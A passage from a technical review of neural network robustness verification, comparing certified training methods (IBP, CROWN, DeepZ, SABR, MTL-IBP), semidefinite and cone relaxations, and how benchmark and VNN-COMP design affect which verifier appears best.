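| hBox | 83.7 | 83.7 | 26.3 | 50.3 | 73.4 |
| DeepZ | 0.4 | 25.8 | 69.8 | 74.0 | 60.9 |
| CROWN | 0 | 0.3 | 65.2 | 70.2 | 55.1 |
| CROWN-IBP throughout | 0 | 0.2 | 59.5 | 67.6 | 75.4 |
| CROWN-IBP, then IBP | 86.6 | 86.6 | 32.8 | 60.3 | 78.0 |

(The original table seems to have its CROWN and DeepZ columns the wrong way round. The results for networks verified with their own relaxation match the paper's main results only if the two columns change places, as they do here.)

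The verifier used in training generally certifies the most images. On the IBP-trained network, IBP certifies 86.8% of images and CROWN certifies 46.7%. On the CROWN-trained network, CROWN certifies 70.2% and IBP certifies none. The one clear exception is the DeepZ-trained network, on which CROWN certifies 4.2 percentage points more than DeepZ does. CROWN and DeepZ share an upper line and differ only in the lower one, so training for one also helps the other.

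The results for hBox help explain why IBP fails on the other networks. At radius 0.1, on a convolutional network trained with CROWN, IBP certified 0.1% of images and hBox certified 87.8%. On one trained with DeepZ, the figures were 12.0% and 92.6%. hBox uses the same constants as IBP at unstable neurons, so its whole advantage comes from the cancellation it preserves through stable neurons. Lost cancellation therefore accounts for most of IBP's failure on these two networks. At radius 0.3, hBox also did badly, probably because more neurons are unstable. On deeper, fully connected networks trained with CROWN or DeepZ, it certified almost nothing even at 0.1.

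Jovanović and colleagues ran a second check on six fully connected networks, each trained differently. Using one image, they tracked each relaxation's lower bound on one output as they shifted the first-layer weights. The relaxation used to train a network typically gave the tightest bound. This result agrees with the table, though a single image is weak evidence.

### A network trained with semidefinite bounds

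The same pattern appears with relaxations much tighter than the triangle LP. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) tested an MNIST network whose training loss included a penalty based on a semidefinite program (SDP). For verification, they used the SDP relaxation from Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018).

The triangle LP relaxes each neuron separately, whereas an SDP also tracks products of variables. For a ReLU with input s and output z, the exact conditions are

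z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z(z − s) = 0.

The vector v contains the number 1, all the inputs and all the activations. The matrix vvᵀ contains every product of two entries of v, and the conditions above are linear in these products. The SDP searches over all matrices that meet these linear conditions and have no negative eigenvalues. The matrix vvᵀ also has rank one, and dropping that requirement makes the problem convex but the bound loose.

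Maleki and colleagues' own verifier is a compromise between the LP and the SDP. It starts from the triangle relaxation and adds variables for a small selection of products. If w, p and q stand for ab, a² and b², the relaxation requires w² ≤ pq. These constraints make the problem a second-order cone program, which takes far less computation than an SDP.

The network had one hidden layer of 500 neurons. At radius 0.1, the LP certified 12.31% of images, the cone relaxation 52.31% and the SDP 86.15%, while 90.00% survived a PGD attack. All four percentages are whole numbers of images out of 130, so the sample was probably small. The cone relaxation took 0.31 minutes per image and the SDP 329 minutes. Running the LP first, then the cone relaxation, and then the SDP only for classes still undecided also certified 86.15%, but took 71 minutes.

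With the same intermediate bounds and linear constraints, the SDP is always at least as tight as the cone relaxation, which is always at least as tight as the LP. The order of the three results was therefore predictable, but not the size of the gaps. On the SDP-trained network, switching from the LP to the SDP raised certified accuracy by 74 points. On an IBP-trained MNIST network at the same radius, Gowal and colleagues' exact solver lowered IBP's verified error by only 0.7 points.

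Part of that gap may come from how Maleki and colleagues ran the LP. They used Wong and Kolter's relaxation in PyTorch instead of the optimisation solver they used for the other two. If this gave Wong and Kolter's fast bound rather than the LP's true optimum, an exact LP would certify more than 12.31%.

### Why most certified training uses intervals

In experiments by Jovanović and colleagues, the tightest relaxations did not produce the networks with the highest certified accuracy, although one would expect them to if every relaxation works best on networks trained with it. They call this the paradox of certified training. On the convolutional MNIST network at radius 0.3, training and verifying with IBP gave 86.8%, compared with 70.2% for CROWN and 69.8% for DeepZ. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP reached 29.0% and the other relaxations between 20.0% and 24.3%, except for CROWN, which ran out of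 memory.

A provably tighter relaxation certifies at least as many images as a looser one on any given network. This includes the network on which the looser relaxation certifies the most images, so the tighter relaxation's best network must be at least as good. hBox is provably tighter than IBP, yet training with it gave 83.7%, so the training must have failed to find the better networks.

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss. One is discontinuity, which they illustrate with a network that outputs ReLU(z) + 1, where z = x + w, x lies between −1 and 1, and w is a parameter. For any w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1, and IBP gives this bound. If w is slightly negative, CROWN's default lower line for the ReLU has slope 0, and CROWN gives the same bound. If w is slightly positive, the slope becomes 1 and CROWN's bound is (x + w) + 1 ≥ w, which is barely above 0.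 A tiny change in w can therefore drop the bound from 1 to about 0, and the gradient on either side does not reflect the drop.

The other property is sensitivity to the weights. The upper line of CROWN and DeepZ has slope u/(u − l), and both u and l depend on the weights. Backward substitution combines many of these fractions, so the final bound is a ratio of polynomials in the size of a weight change. For a network with five affine layers of up to 400 neurons, the degree of these polynomials could in principle reach about 10¹². For IBP the degree is 1, so the bound is piecewise linear in the size of a change to the first-layer weights. High-degree losses tend to have many local optima where gradient descent can get stuck.

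Each of the four tighter relaxations has at least one of these problems and IBP has neither, but this is only a correlation across five methods. To test continuity more directly, Jovanović and colleagues made IBP looser by widening the interval before every ReLU. When they added a constant 2 at each end, certified accuracy at 0.3 was 73.4%. They also tried adding an amount between 0 and 2 that jumped as the bounds changed, which is never looser than adding the constant. With few jumps, certified accuracy rose to 78.3%, but with many, training failed and certified accuracy fell to 11.3%. Discontinuity can therefore outweigh the benefit of tighter bounds, but a small amount of it does little harm.

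The paradox almost disappears at small radii. At a radius of 0.1 on the convolutional network, DeepZ reached 94.9%, IBP 94.6% and CROWN 94.5%, and on the fully connected network DeepZ beat IBP by three points. At larger radii IBP gave better networks and took much less time and memory, which explains why it became the usual choice.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* notes recent work showing that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions. Some of this work tries to overcome the optimisation problems. Jovanović (2022), in *Why Tighter Convex Relaxations Harm Certified Training*, thought it more promising to keep the existing relaxations and change the training procedure. Most later progress came from taking this approach with IBP.

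### Methods between PGD and IBP

Four methods try to combine the accuracy of adversarial training with the verifiability of IBP training:

- COLT (2020) encloses the values that a hidden layer can take in a convex region and runs an attack inside that region. The later layers therefore train on hidden values that may be worse than any real input could produce. COLT uses no interval bounds.
- IBP-R (2022) trains on ordinary adversarial examples and adds a penalty on the area of the ReLU relaxations, which it computes from IBP bounds.
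- SABR (2022) runs an attack, puts a small box around the result and propagates only that box with IBP. The box has radius λε, where λ lies between 0 and 1.
- MTL-IBP (2023) computes the adversarial loss and the IBP loss over the full box, and minimises the weighted average (1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_IBP.

At λ = 1 or α = 1, the last two methods become IBP training, and at 0 they become adversarial training. In between, their losses may not be upper bounds on the worst-case loss. SABR's small box, for example, may leave out the worst input. Any certificate is still valid, because a separate verifier checks the network after training.

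*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* reports the propagation tightness of the first three methods on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

| Training | Radius | Tightness | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
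| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |

All of these tightness values lie between those for PGD and pure IBP training. At 2/255, the network with the best certified accuracy, 62.0%, has an IBP box about 30 times too wide. Pure IBP training gave far tighter bounds but only 51.3% certified accuracy. So a network can have high certified accuracy without tight interval bounds if the verifier is strong enough. But at 8/255, the networks with tight interval bounds also had the highest certified accuracy.

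Experiments with SABR on a seven-layer network show the same tradeoff within a single method. At ε = 2/255, reducing λ from 1 lowered the tightness sharply, while both standard and certified accuracy rose until λ reached 0.4, where the tightness fell below 0.5. Tightness depends mainly on the size of the propagated box, which has radius λε in SABR. A mixed method can therefore behave like adversarial training when this radius is small and like IBP when it is large.

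### What intervals alone would miss

Tightness also gives a rough estimate of how many images IBP could certify on these networks. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the radius that IBP can certify is the true robust radius multiplied by the tightness. For IBP to certify an image at 2/255 on the IBP-R network, the image would therefore have to be robust up to about 61/255 (2/255 divided by 0.033). Few if any CIFAR-10 images would be that robust, since only 27.9% were certified at 8/255 even on a network trained for that radius.

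For SABR at 2/255, the same calculation gives 11 steps, so IBP would miss most of the images that a stronger verifier can certify. For SABR at 8/255, it gives 8.4 steps, so IBP would miss few of them. These estimates are crude because they use one average tightness for all images and many neurons can switch over a range of 61 steps. But they show why mixed methods need a stronger verifier at small radii.

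Researchers therefore use branch and bound, and the interval part of the training loss helps make this feasible by reducing the number of unstable neurons. Verification still takes a lot of computation. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per input, Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,585 hours to verify their SABR networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 1,311 hours for MTL-IBP. With a limit of 100 seconds, the totals fell to 227 and 208 hours, and the best tradeoffs between standard and certified accuracy stayed the same. They argue that the field should aim for networks that can be verified with little computation instead of extending time limits to certify a few more inputs.

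Branch and bound cannot make up for a complete lack of certified training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* compares two seven-layer CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, one trained adversarially and the other with a mixed loss. At 2/255, the first network withstood a strong set of attacks on 73.3% of test images and the second on 70.7%. Branch and bound, given up to 600 seconds per image, certified 1.2% of the first 500 test images on the first network and 64.4% on the second. The mixed loss lowered measured robustness by less than three points and made most of the remaining robustness provable.

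### Distillation and fairer tuning in 2026

The adversarially trained network in that comparison was also a teacher for the other network. In distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher as well as to fit the labels. The student's loss was based on CC-IBP, which is closely related to MTL-IBP and averages the margins of the adversarial example with the IBP margins before computing a single loss. Another loss term pulled the activations in the student's last hidden layer towards the teacher's.

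Distillation gave modest but fairly consistent gains over CC-IBP alone. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, standard accuracy rose from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, standard accuracy rose by about one point, but the change in certified accuracy was within the margin of error.

Melis and colleagues use a simpler combination. Their student is trained to match the teacher's class probabilities when given an adversarial example, and a separate IBP loss, which does not depend on the teacher, makes the student verifiable. In a comparison under the same conditions, certified accuracy was up to 5.40 points higher with this method than with training the student to match the teacher's hidden activations.

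Both methods keep IBP in the loss and are meant to recover some of the accuracy that IBP training loses. Verifying their networks still requires more than IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* found that peak certified accuracy was lower even with the better of CROWN and IBP than with branch and bound.

To see how much of the reported progress comes from tuning, Kaulen and colleagues tuned IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP with the same automated search and compared the best tradeoffs each could reach. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, all the best networks came from SABR and MTL-IBP. At 8/255, all four methods produced some of the best networks, and the differences were small. This fits the tightness results, since SABR at 8/255 is already close to pure IBP.

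Their tuning of CROWN-IBP training shows a similar change with radius. The best results at 2/255 came from keeping a good deal of the CROWN-IBP bound in the loss until the end, while good results at 8/255 required finishing on almost pure IBP bounds.

To save time, Kaulen and colleagues judged each network in their search by what IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN could certify, and ran branch and bound only on the best candidates. They may therefore have missed networks that only branch and bound can certify. They also tuned on the test set, as is common in the field. When they tuned on separate validation data for CIFAR-10, every method did worse, so published accuracies in this field are probably too high.

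### When the test radius differs from the training radius

A network trained to be verifiable at one radius may not be verifiable at a slightly larger one. Maleki and colleagues took MNIST networks trained with CROWN-IBP or DeepPoly bounds and verified them at several radii, using 300 test images.

| Training | Training radius | Test radius | Certified by cone relaxation | Accuracy under PGD attack |
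|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 0.1 | 0.1 | 94.33% | 94.67% |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.1 | 0.15 | 8.00% | 32.00% |
| DeepPoly | 0.1 | 0.1 | 94.67% | 94.67% |
| DeepPoly | 0.1 | 0.15 | 7.33% | 34.33% |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.3 | 0.2 | 88.33% | 90.00% |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.3 | 0.3 | 83.33% | 85.67% |

At its training radius of 0.1, the first CROWN-IBP network can be certified on almost all the images that survive the attack. At 0.15 the network is much less robust, since the attack succeeds far more often. It is also harder to verify, and the cone relaxation certifies only a quarter of the images that survive. Testing below the training radius does not cause these problems, as results for the network trained at 0.3 show.

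The certified training loss depends only on bounds over the training box, so it does not encourage stable neurons or tight bounds outside that box. Maleki and colleagues point out that a larger radius can make more ReLUs unstable and branching more demanding. In their tests at radius 0.15, α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on the two networks, even with smaller batches, so the CROWN-IBP network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 8% to 32%. The SDP-trained network is also sensitive to the radius. When the test radius rose from 0.1 to 0.12, the share of images certified by the cone relaxation fell from 52.31% to 13.85%, and the LP's share fell from 12.31% to zero.

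The radius also affects how much the choice of verifier matters. The convolutional network that Jovanović and colleagues selected for IBP at radius 0.1 was trained at 0.2. At 0.1, IBP certified 94.6% of images on it, CROWN 92.9% and DeepZ 92.3%. On the network they trained and tested at 0.3, the certified rates for the same three verifiers ranged from 86.8% down to 12.4%. Training at a larger radius than the test radius is common, and Kaulen and colleagues found that it was among the settings that most affected the balance between standard and certified accuracy.

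## How the choice of test networks decides a verifier comparison

Whether IBP or CROWN gives tighter bounds depends on how the network was trained. A ranking based on their average results over a set of networks therefore depends on which networks are in the set.

### How the mix changes the winner

The experiment by Li and colleagues, with seven architectures each trained two ways, shows how strong this effect can be. On the networks with CROWN-IBP training, IBP certified 31.0% of images on average and CROWN 17.4%. On the PGD-trained networks, IBP certified 0% and CROWN 4.3%. Suppose that a share p of a benchmark's networks have certified training and the rest have PGD training. The expected averages are

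IBP: 31.0p

CROWN: 17.4p + 4.3(1 − p)

These are equal at p = 0.24. CROWN leads if p is lower, and IBP leads if it is higher.

If one verifier leads by a points on the certifiably trained networks and the other leads by b points on the rest, they tie when the share of certifiably trained networks is p = b/(a + b). Here a is 13.6 and b is only 4.3, because even the better verifier certifies few images on PGD-trained networks. IBP therefore comes out ahead when more than about 24% of the test networks are certifiably trained.

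Including CROWN-IBP in the comparison gives a third possible winner. The table shows the average certified accuracy for several mixes, in percent.

| Share with certified training | IBP | CROWN-IBP | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.10 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 0.25 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| 0.50 | 15.5 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 31.0 | 28.4 | 17.4 |

CROWN-IBP ranks first when the share is between 0.21 and 0.33. That range is not very reliable, because CROWN-IBP's only successes on PGD-trained networks were on nine images, all with the same network.

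The point at which IBP and CROWN tie also depends on the 60-second time limit, which probably explains at least some of CROWN's zeros on the certifiably trained Conv C and Conv D. Leaving out those two architectures moves that point from 0.24 to 0.51. On an evenly split benchmark, it changes the results from 15.5% for IBP and 10.9% for CROWN to 15.1% and 15.2%.

The scoring rule matters too. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification tools, divides each tool's points on a benchmark by the highest total that any tool reached there, and then adds up the results. As Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, explain, this gives every benchmark the same weight, however many instances it has. (An instance is one property to check on one network.)

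Suppose the PGD-trained and certifiably trained networks formed two such benchmarks, with IBP and CROWN as the only entrants. CROWN would score 100 on the PGD-trained networks and 56 on the certifiably trained ones, and IBP would score 0 and 100. CROWN would win 156 to 100, even though IBP certified 217 images across the 14 networks and CROWN certified 152. Under this rule, IBP would tie CROWN only if about 70% of the benchmarks used certifiably trained networks.

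In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König compares verifiers over many networks and concludes that different tools do best on different networks, data sets and perturbation radii. Training, size and architecture may each account for some of this variation. Isolating the effect of training requires networks that differ only in how they were trained.

### Networks on which verifiers barely differ

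Some networks are little help in deciding which verifier is better, whatever their share of the benchmark. On Li and colleagues' certifiably trained networks, for example, the average accuracy under attack is 33.1%, so even a perfect verifier could improve on IBP by at most 2.1 points. The methods differ very little in certified accuracy on such networks, though they still differ in running time.

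PGD-trained networks leave much more room for improvement, since their average accuracy under attack is 29.7% and CROWN certifies only 4.3%. But on three of the seven networks, every verifier scored zero, so a new method could have far tighter bounds than CROWN and still score zero. Li and colleagues report that most kinds of verifier certify almost nothing on larger models, because complete methods are too slow and many incomplete ones are too loose. Testing at many radii, as Jovanović and colleagues did, can still reveal differences between verifiers.

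Some competition benchmarks are also too easy or too hard to separate verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes results for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool entered as a baseline. It runs a PGD attack to look for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property with CROWN and finally with α-CROWN, without branch and bound. Its developer, Konstantin Kaulen, wanted it partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy to separate modern tools. On a malware-classification benchmark, it solved 149 of 150 instances, one fewer than the competition's winner, α,β-CROWN. No tool proved any property on a traffic-sign benchmark of 45 instances.

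One response is to make easy networks harder to verify. ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, takes a network and a property and builds a second network that computes the same function but has more unstable neurons. The extra difficulty therefore comes entirely from how the weights represent the function. On the 2026 benchmark of original and modified networks, SuperSimple proved 28 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 96. But α,β-CROWN and another tool, Vibecheck, each solved all 120 instances, so even this benchmark no longer distinguishes between the top tools.

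### What VNN-COMP reports about training

VNN-COMP 2026 had 24 benchmarks in its regular track. The published descriptions name an adversarial or certified training method for seven of them. The table shows how many properties α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple proved on each.

| Benchmark | Training | Instances | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | PGD, with a small IBP loss on one of two networks | 200 | 123 | no entry |
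| YOLO | adversarial | 72 | 66 | 8 |
| safeNLP | PGD | 1,080 | 418 | 161 |
| CIFAR-100 | with CROWN bounds | 200 | 127 | 0 |
| LSNC-ReLU | certified, with branch and bound | 80 | 68 | no entry |
| CORA | standard, IBP and set-based | 180 | 25 | 21 |
| Challenging Certified Training | MTL-IBP | 60 | 27 | 0 |

The descriptions of the other 17 do not include whether the networks were robustly trained. Robust training does not apply to two of them, because their proposers constructed the weights directly. SAT ReLU encodes logical formulas, and TLL Verify Bench uses randomly generated networks.

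Which tool wins the competition probably does not depend much on the mix of test networks. α,β-CROWN proved the most properties, or tied for the most, on six of the seven benchmarks in the table. The exception is ViT, where a tool called ACT proved all 200. Branch and bound lets α,β-CROWN tighten bounds that start out loose. The mix matters more in comparisons of incomplete verifiers.

The choice of test networks can also change the order of the lower-ranked verifiers. On the MTL-IBP benchmark, NeuralSAT proved 16 properties and PyRAT proved six, although PyRAT finished ahead overall. On ViT, PyRAT proved 70 and NeuralSAT 63. These benchmarks differ in architecture as well as training, so the reversal cannot be attributed to training alone.

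Even the two networks in ViT differ in both architecture and training. One has two layers and was trained with PGD at 2/255. The other has three layers and a smaller patch size, and was trained with PGD at 1/255 and an IBP loss of weight 0.01. The competition tests both at 1/255 and publishes one combined total. If one network turned out easier to verify, the cause could be the IBP loss, the architecture or the training radius.

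### The CORA benchmark

The CORA benchmark, proposed by the developers of the verifier of the same name, comes closest to a controlled comparison. It uses one architecture, with seven layers of 250 neurons, trained on each of three data sets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the house-number photographs of SVHN) in three ways: standard training, IBP training and set-based training. Set-based training propagates zonotopes, which, unlike boxes, can record linear dependence between neurons. The benchmark has nine networks and 180 instances.

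The published scores combine all three training methods. The list of individual results identifies instances only by number, but their order suggests that the methods produced very different networks. The tools proved 26 properties in total, and each is the third in a group of three consecutive instances.

| Place in each group of three | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 57 | 3 |
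| Second | 0 | 39 | 21 |
| Third | 26 | 31 | 3 |

This pattern is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The most plausible explanation is that the list cycles through the three training methods in the same order for each image, so all the proofs come from networks trained the same way. The contrast is clearest in the first 60 instances, which seem to be the MNIST ones. Within each group of three, tools disproved 18 of the 20 properties in first position, left 19 of the 20 in second position undecided, and proved all 20 in third position.

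The list does not show which training method was in third place. IBP and set-based training both aim to make verification easier, so if this reading is right, at least one of them led to no proofs. A test radius well above the training radius could cause this, but the competition report gives neither radius for this benchmark.

Agate, a tool whose proofs relied on basic interval propagation and splitting the input box, proved none of the 26 properties. Nearly all of its 254 proofs in the competition came from networks with five or 30 inputs, where splitting the input is practical. This suggests that plain interval bounds were too loose on the provable CORA networks, which would be surprising if those networks were trained with IBP at a suitable radius. But the evidence is weak because Agate was unfinished and had at least one serious bug.

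The combined score also depends heavily on attacks, because a counterexample earns ten points, the same as a proof, and 127 of the 153 decided instances have counterexamples. SuperSimple found 126 of them and scored 96.7 out of 100. The gap is larger when only proofs are counted, with 21 for SuperSimple and 25 for α,β-CROWN. Networks that are not robust produce many counterexamples, so including them makes a benchmark test attacks more than bounds.

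### Selecting instances with a verifier

Benchmark designers often remove easy instances, and the verifier they use to identify these can bias the comparison. For both ViT and CIFAR-100, the α,β-CROWN team removed instances that ordinary CROWN could verify. This makes the benchmark harder but also guarantees that ordinary CROWN will prove almost nothing. This filter partly explains SuperSimple's zero on CIFAR-100.

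The same filter would be especially misleading on an IBP-trained network. On the MNIST network that Zhang and colleagues trained with IBP for radius 0.3, IBP certified 89% of images and CROWN certified 35%. Removing every image that CROWN certified would leave a set on which IBP certifies at least 83% of images and CROWN certifies none. Filtering with IBP instead would reduce IBP's score to zero.

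Kaulen used running time to select the instances in Challenging Certified Training. He trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. About 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out. For the benchmark, he took ten properties per network: two solved within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that timed out.

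Timeouts therefore make up 30% of the benchmark, six times their share in the full set. SuperSimple proved none of the 60 properties, which shows that the selected instances are hard for CROWN and α-CROWN, but not that these methods fail on most properties of MTL-IBP networks. Also reporting results for a random sample would make this distinction clear.

### What a comparison should report

A verifier comparison is most useful when it uses one architecture, trained on the same data with several methods, and reports each verifier's results separately for each method. The methods should include at least standard or adversarial training, IBP training, and a mixed method such as MTL-IBP, because interval bounds behave differently on each. Every certified accuracy should be reported with the accuracy under attack, because the gap between them is the most a better verifier could gain.

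A verifier comparison should report results separately for each training method instead of averaging across them. Readers who need a single number can then weight the results by the mix of networks they expect to verify. They cannot do this from the average alone, because many different sets of results can produce the same average.

The training radius should appear beside the test radius because it also affects the ranking. The ViT description gives both radii, so readers can see that the PGD-only network is tested at half its training radius.

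For CROWN and related methods, a report also needs to include the rule for choosing the lower bounding line. If a table lists only "CROWN", readers can't tell whether the method used the default slopes, which can do far worse than IBP on an IBP-trained network.

The source of the intermediate bounds matters for the same reason. If two papers use different bounds, their LP results may differ for reasons unrelated to the LP itself.

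Competition results make these details harder to recover. VNN-COMP lets teams set their tools' parameters, and some teams adjust their method for each benchmark. NNV's developers, for example, choose its initial analysis to suit the networks and properties. This is reasonable in a contest between whole systems, but a good score may then reflect careful configuration as much as tight bounds. The organisers of VNN-COMP 2026 list reducing tool tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

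Finally, comparisons should count timeouts separately from failed proofs. VNN-COMP gives a timeout, an error and an "unknown" the same zero points, although more time or better hardware could turn a timeout into a proof. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and took 18 to 20 seconds for most of its CORA proofs, against an average limit of 30 seconds. Some of the proofs it missed may have needed only a little more time.

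Timeouts can make it unclear which of two networks is more robust. Among Kaulen's MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard-width one has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of properties timed out. A wider version has a certified accuracy of 60.28%, with 14.33% timed out. If all the properties that timed out held, the wider network would have the higher certified accuracy, at 74.61% compared with 72.62%.

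### When certifiably trained networks are the right test

People who plan to deploy only networks with certified training have a good reason not to test on a broad mix, because a verifier's results on PGD-trained networks are irrelevant to them. In the earlier calculation, their share p is 1, and IBP is the right choice if their training resembles Li and colleagues'. Adding PGD-trained networks for balance could lead them to choose a worse verifier.

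Kaulen makes a similar case for the MTL-IBP benchmark. He argues that better certified training has limited practical value if verifiers can't prove the resulting guarantees with a reasonable amount of computation. A benchmark that tests whether they can should use the networks that current certified training produces, even though these are unlike most networks in use.

This argument supports testing verifiers on networks trained with the certified training method that people will use, rather than on certifiably trained networks in general. A benchmark of IBP-trained networks would be a poor guide for a team that trains with CROWN bounds, because IBP can fail completely on that team's networks.

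A team that controls both training and verification can choose them together. The leaderboard in Li and colleagues' survey is more useful to such a team than a ranking of verifiers, because each entry pairs a training method with a verifier. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best entry with interval verification reached 34.97% certified accuracy, and the best with CROWN-style linear bounds reached 33.38%. The interval combination certified more images, but this doesn't mean interval bounds are tighter, because the two results come from different networks.

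Li and colleagues set developers of general-purpose verifiers the goal of verifying most networks trained for robustness, including those with only adversarial training, without relying heavily on properties that a particular training method produces. To measure progress towards that goal, developers need separate results for several training methods, including those on which the new verifier does badly.

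## Verifying networks that were not trained to be verified

People often want proofs about a network that someone has already trained, but these can be difficult to get. On Jovanović and colleagues' PGD-trained MNIST network, the best relaxation certified only 11.9% of images at radius 0.3, compared with 69.8% to 86.8% after certified training.

The PGD-trained network is not necessarily less robust. Another 79% of images withstood the attack but were not certified, so they have neither a proof of robustness nor a counterexample.

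### What a failed proof means

A verifier that is too loose can fail to prove that a safe network is safe. A low certified accuracy may therefore reflect the verifier more than the network, and only a counterexample proves that the network is vulnerable.

What to try next depends on why verification failed. If an incomplete verifier finishes with a negative bound, running it for longer will not help, and the user needs a tighter method or an attack. If branch and bound runs out of time, more time may settle the question.

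Maleki and colleagues listed α,β-CROWN's accuracy at radius 0.15 as unavailable instead of zero because it ran out of memory on their 12 GB graphics card. They note that more memory or different settings might let the runs finish.

### Branch and bound with linear bounds

The small two-neuron network from the start shows why splitting helps. With optimised slopes, CROWN's bound on its margin is 0.35. Now split the problem according to whether the second neuron is on or off. If it is on, it outputs exactly x₁, and the lower line with slope 1 for the first neuron gives

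m ≥ (x₁ + x₂ + 1.5) − x₁ + 0.6 = x₂ + 2.1 ≥ 1.1.

If it is off, it outputs 0, and setting the first neuron's slope to 0 gives m ≥ 0.6. The lower of the two bounds is 0.6, which is the true minimum.

In larger networks, the verifier also needs to use the assumption that defines each case. Suppose a case assumes that a neuron's input z is at least 0. Then for any β ≥ 0,

m ≥ m − βz,

so a lower bound on m − βz over the whole box is also a lower bound on m in that case. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to these multipliers, which the verifier optimises along with the slopes α.

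Each split can double the number of cases, so a problem with U unstable neurons can require up to 2ᵁ cases. This is manageable on some small networks. Li and colleagues note that complete verifiers can prove high robustness for small adversarially trained models, while most incomplete verifiers can't. But on the seven-layer CIFAR-10 teacher network described earlier, branch and bound certified only 1.2% of images at an l-infinity radius of 2/255.

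Branch and bound with linear bounds is still the leading general approach. In the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties, while SuperSimple, which does not branch, proved 544. Part of this gap arises because SuperSimple took part in only 17 of the 24 benchmarks, by the organisers' count.

### Semidefinite bounds

Another option is a tighter relaxation, such as the semidefinite programs (SDPs) described earlier, which track products of neurons' values. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) proposed a memory-efficient SDP method for "verification-agnostic" networks, their term for networks trained without verification in mind.

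In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared an SDP with the triangle LP on a fully connected MNIST network. They used perturbations with an l2 radius of 1.0, which limits the Euclidean distance between the original and perturbed images instead of the change to each pixel. The LP certified 9% of images and the SDP certified 53%, while 54% survived a PGD attack. Both used the same intermediate bounds, so the difference comes from the relaxation.

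The SDP took about 18 minutes per image, compared with 75 seconds for the LP. The SDP's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. Chiu and colleagues consider SDPs impractical above about 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and hardware acceleration, including Dathathri and colleagues' method.

### Adding only some of the products

Maleki and colleagues' cone relaxation avoids most of this computation by tracking only a few products. In each hidden layer, it prioritises products of neurons that have wide ranges and strongly influence the margin, and keeps at most 32 with the paper's baseline settings.

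If a product w = ab has factors with ranges [l_a, u_a] and [l_b, u_b], four linear inequalities keep w near its true value. One of them is

w ≥ l_a b + l_b a − l_a l_b,

which follows from (a − l_a)(b − l_b) ≥ 0. These inequalities supplement the cone constraint w² ≤ pq described earlier.

On a small convolutional MNIST network, certified accuracy at an l-infinity radius of 0.010 (about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps) rose from 0% with the LP to 86.67% with the cone relaxation. The network has about 0.8 million parameters and, based on its layer sizes, 18,880 ReLUs. On a similar CIFAR-10 network with about 24,600 ReLUs, certified accuracy rose from 2.00% to 41.02% at radius 0.001, about a quarter of a brightness step.

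Maleki and colleagues do not state how they trained these two networks, but they used standard training for a fully connected MNIST network with two hidden layers. On that network, the LP certified no images at radius 0.04, while the cone relaxation still certified 60% at 0.10.

These gains may reflect the LP baseline more than the cones. The baseline was again Wong and Kolter's relaxation, which Jovanović and colleagues treat as equivalent to DeepZ. In their experiments on convolutional networks with standard training, DeepZ averaged a certified radius of about 0.030 on MNIST and 0.0025 on CIFAR-10. Both are at least 2.5 times the radius at which Maleki and colleagues' baseline certified almost nothing.

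This comparison is not conclusive because the networks differ. But with the baseline settings, the relaxation would add at most 96 products to an MNIST network with 18,880 ReLUs, so the products alone are less likely to explain a gain of 87 percentage points. Running CROWN, α-CROWN and an exactly solved LP on the same networks would show how much the cones contribute.

### SDP-CROWN

SDP-CROWN uses semidefinite programming to improve CROWN's bounds for l2 perturbations. These perturbations keep the input within a ball, but ordinary CROWN builds its bounding lines for the surrounding box, which includes many inputs the adversary can't use. In n dimensions, the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image.

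SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of CROWN's linear bound but recomputes its constant term for the ball. Take

f(x) = −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)

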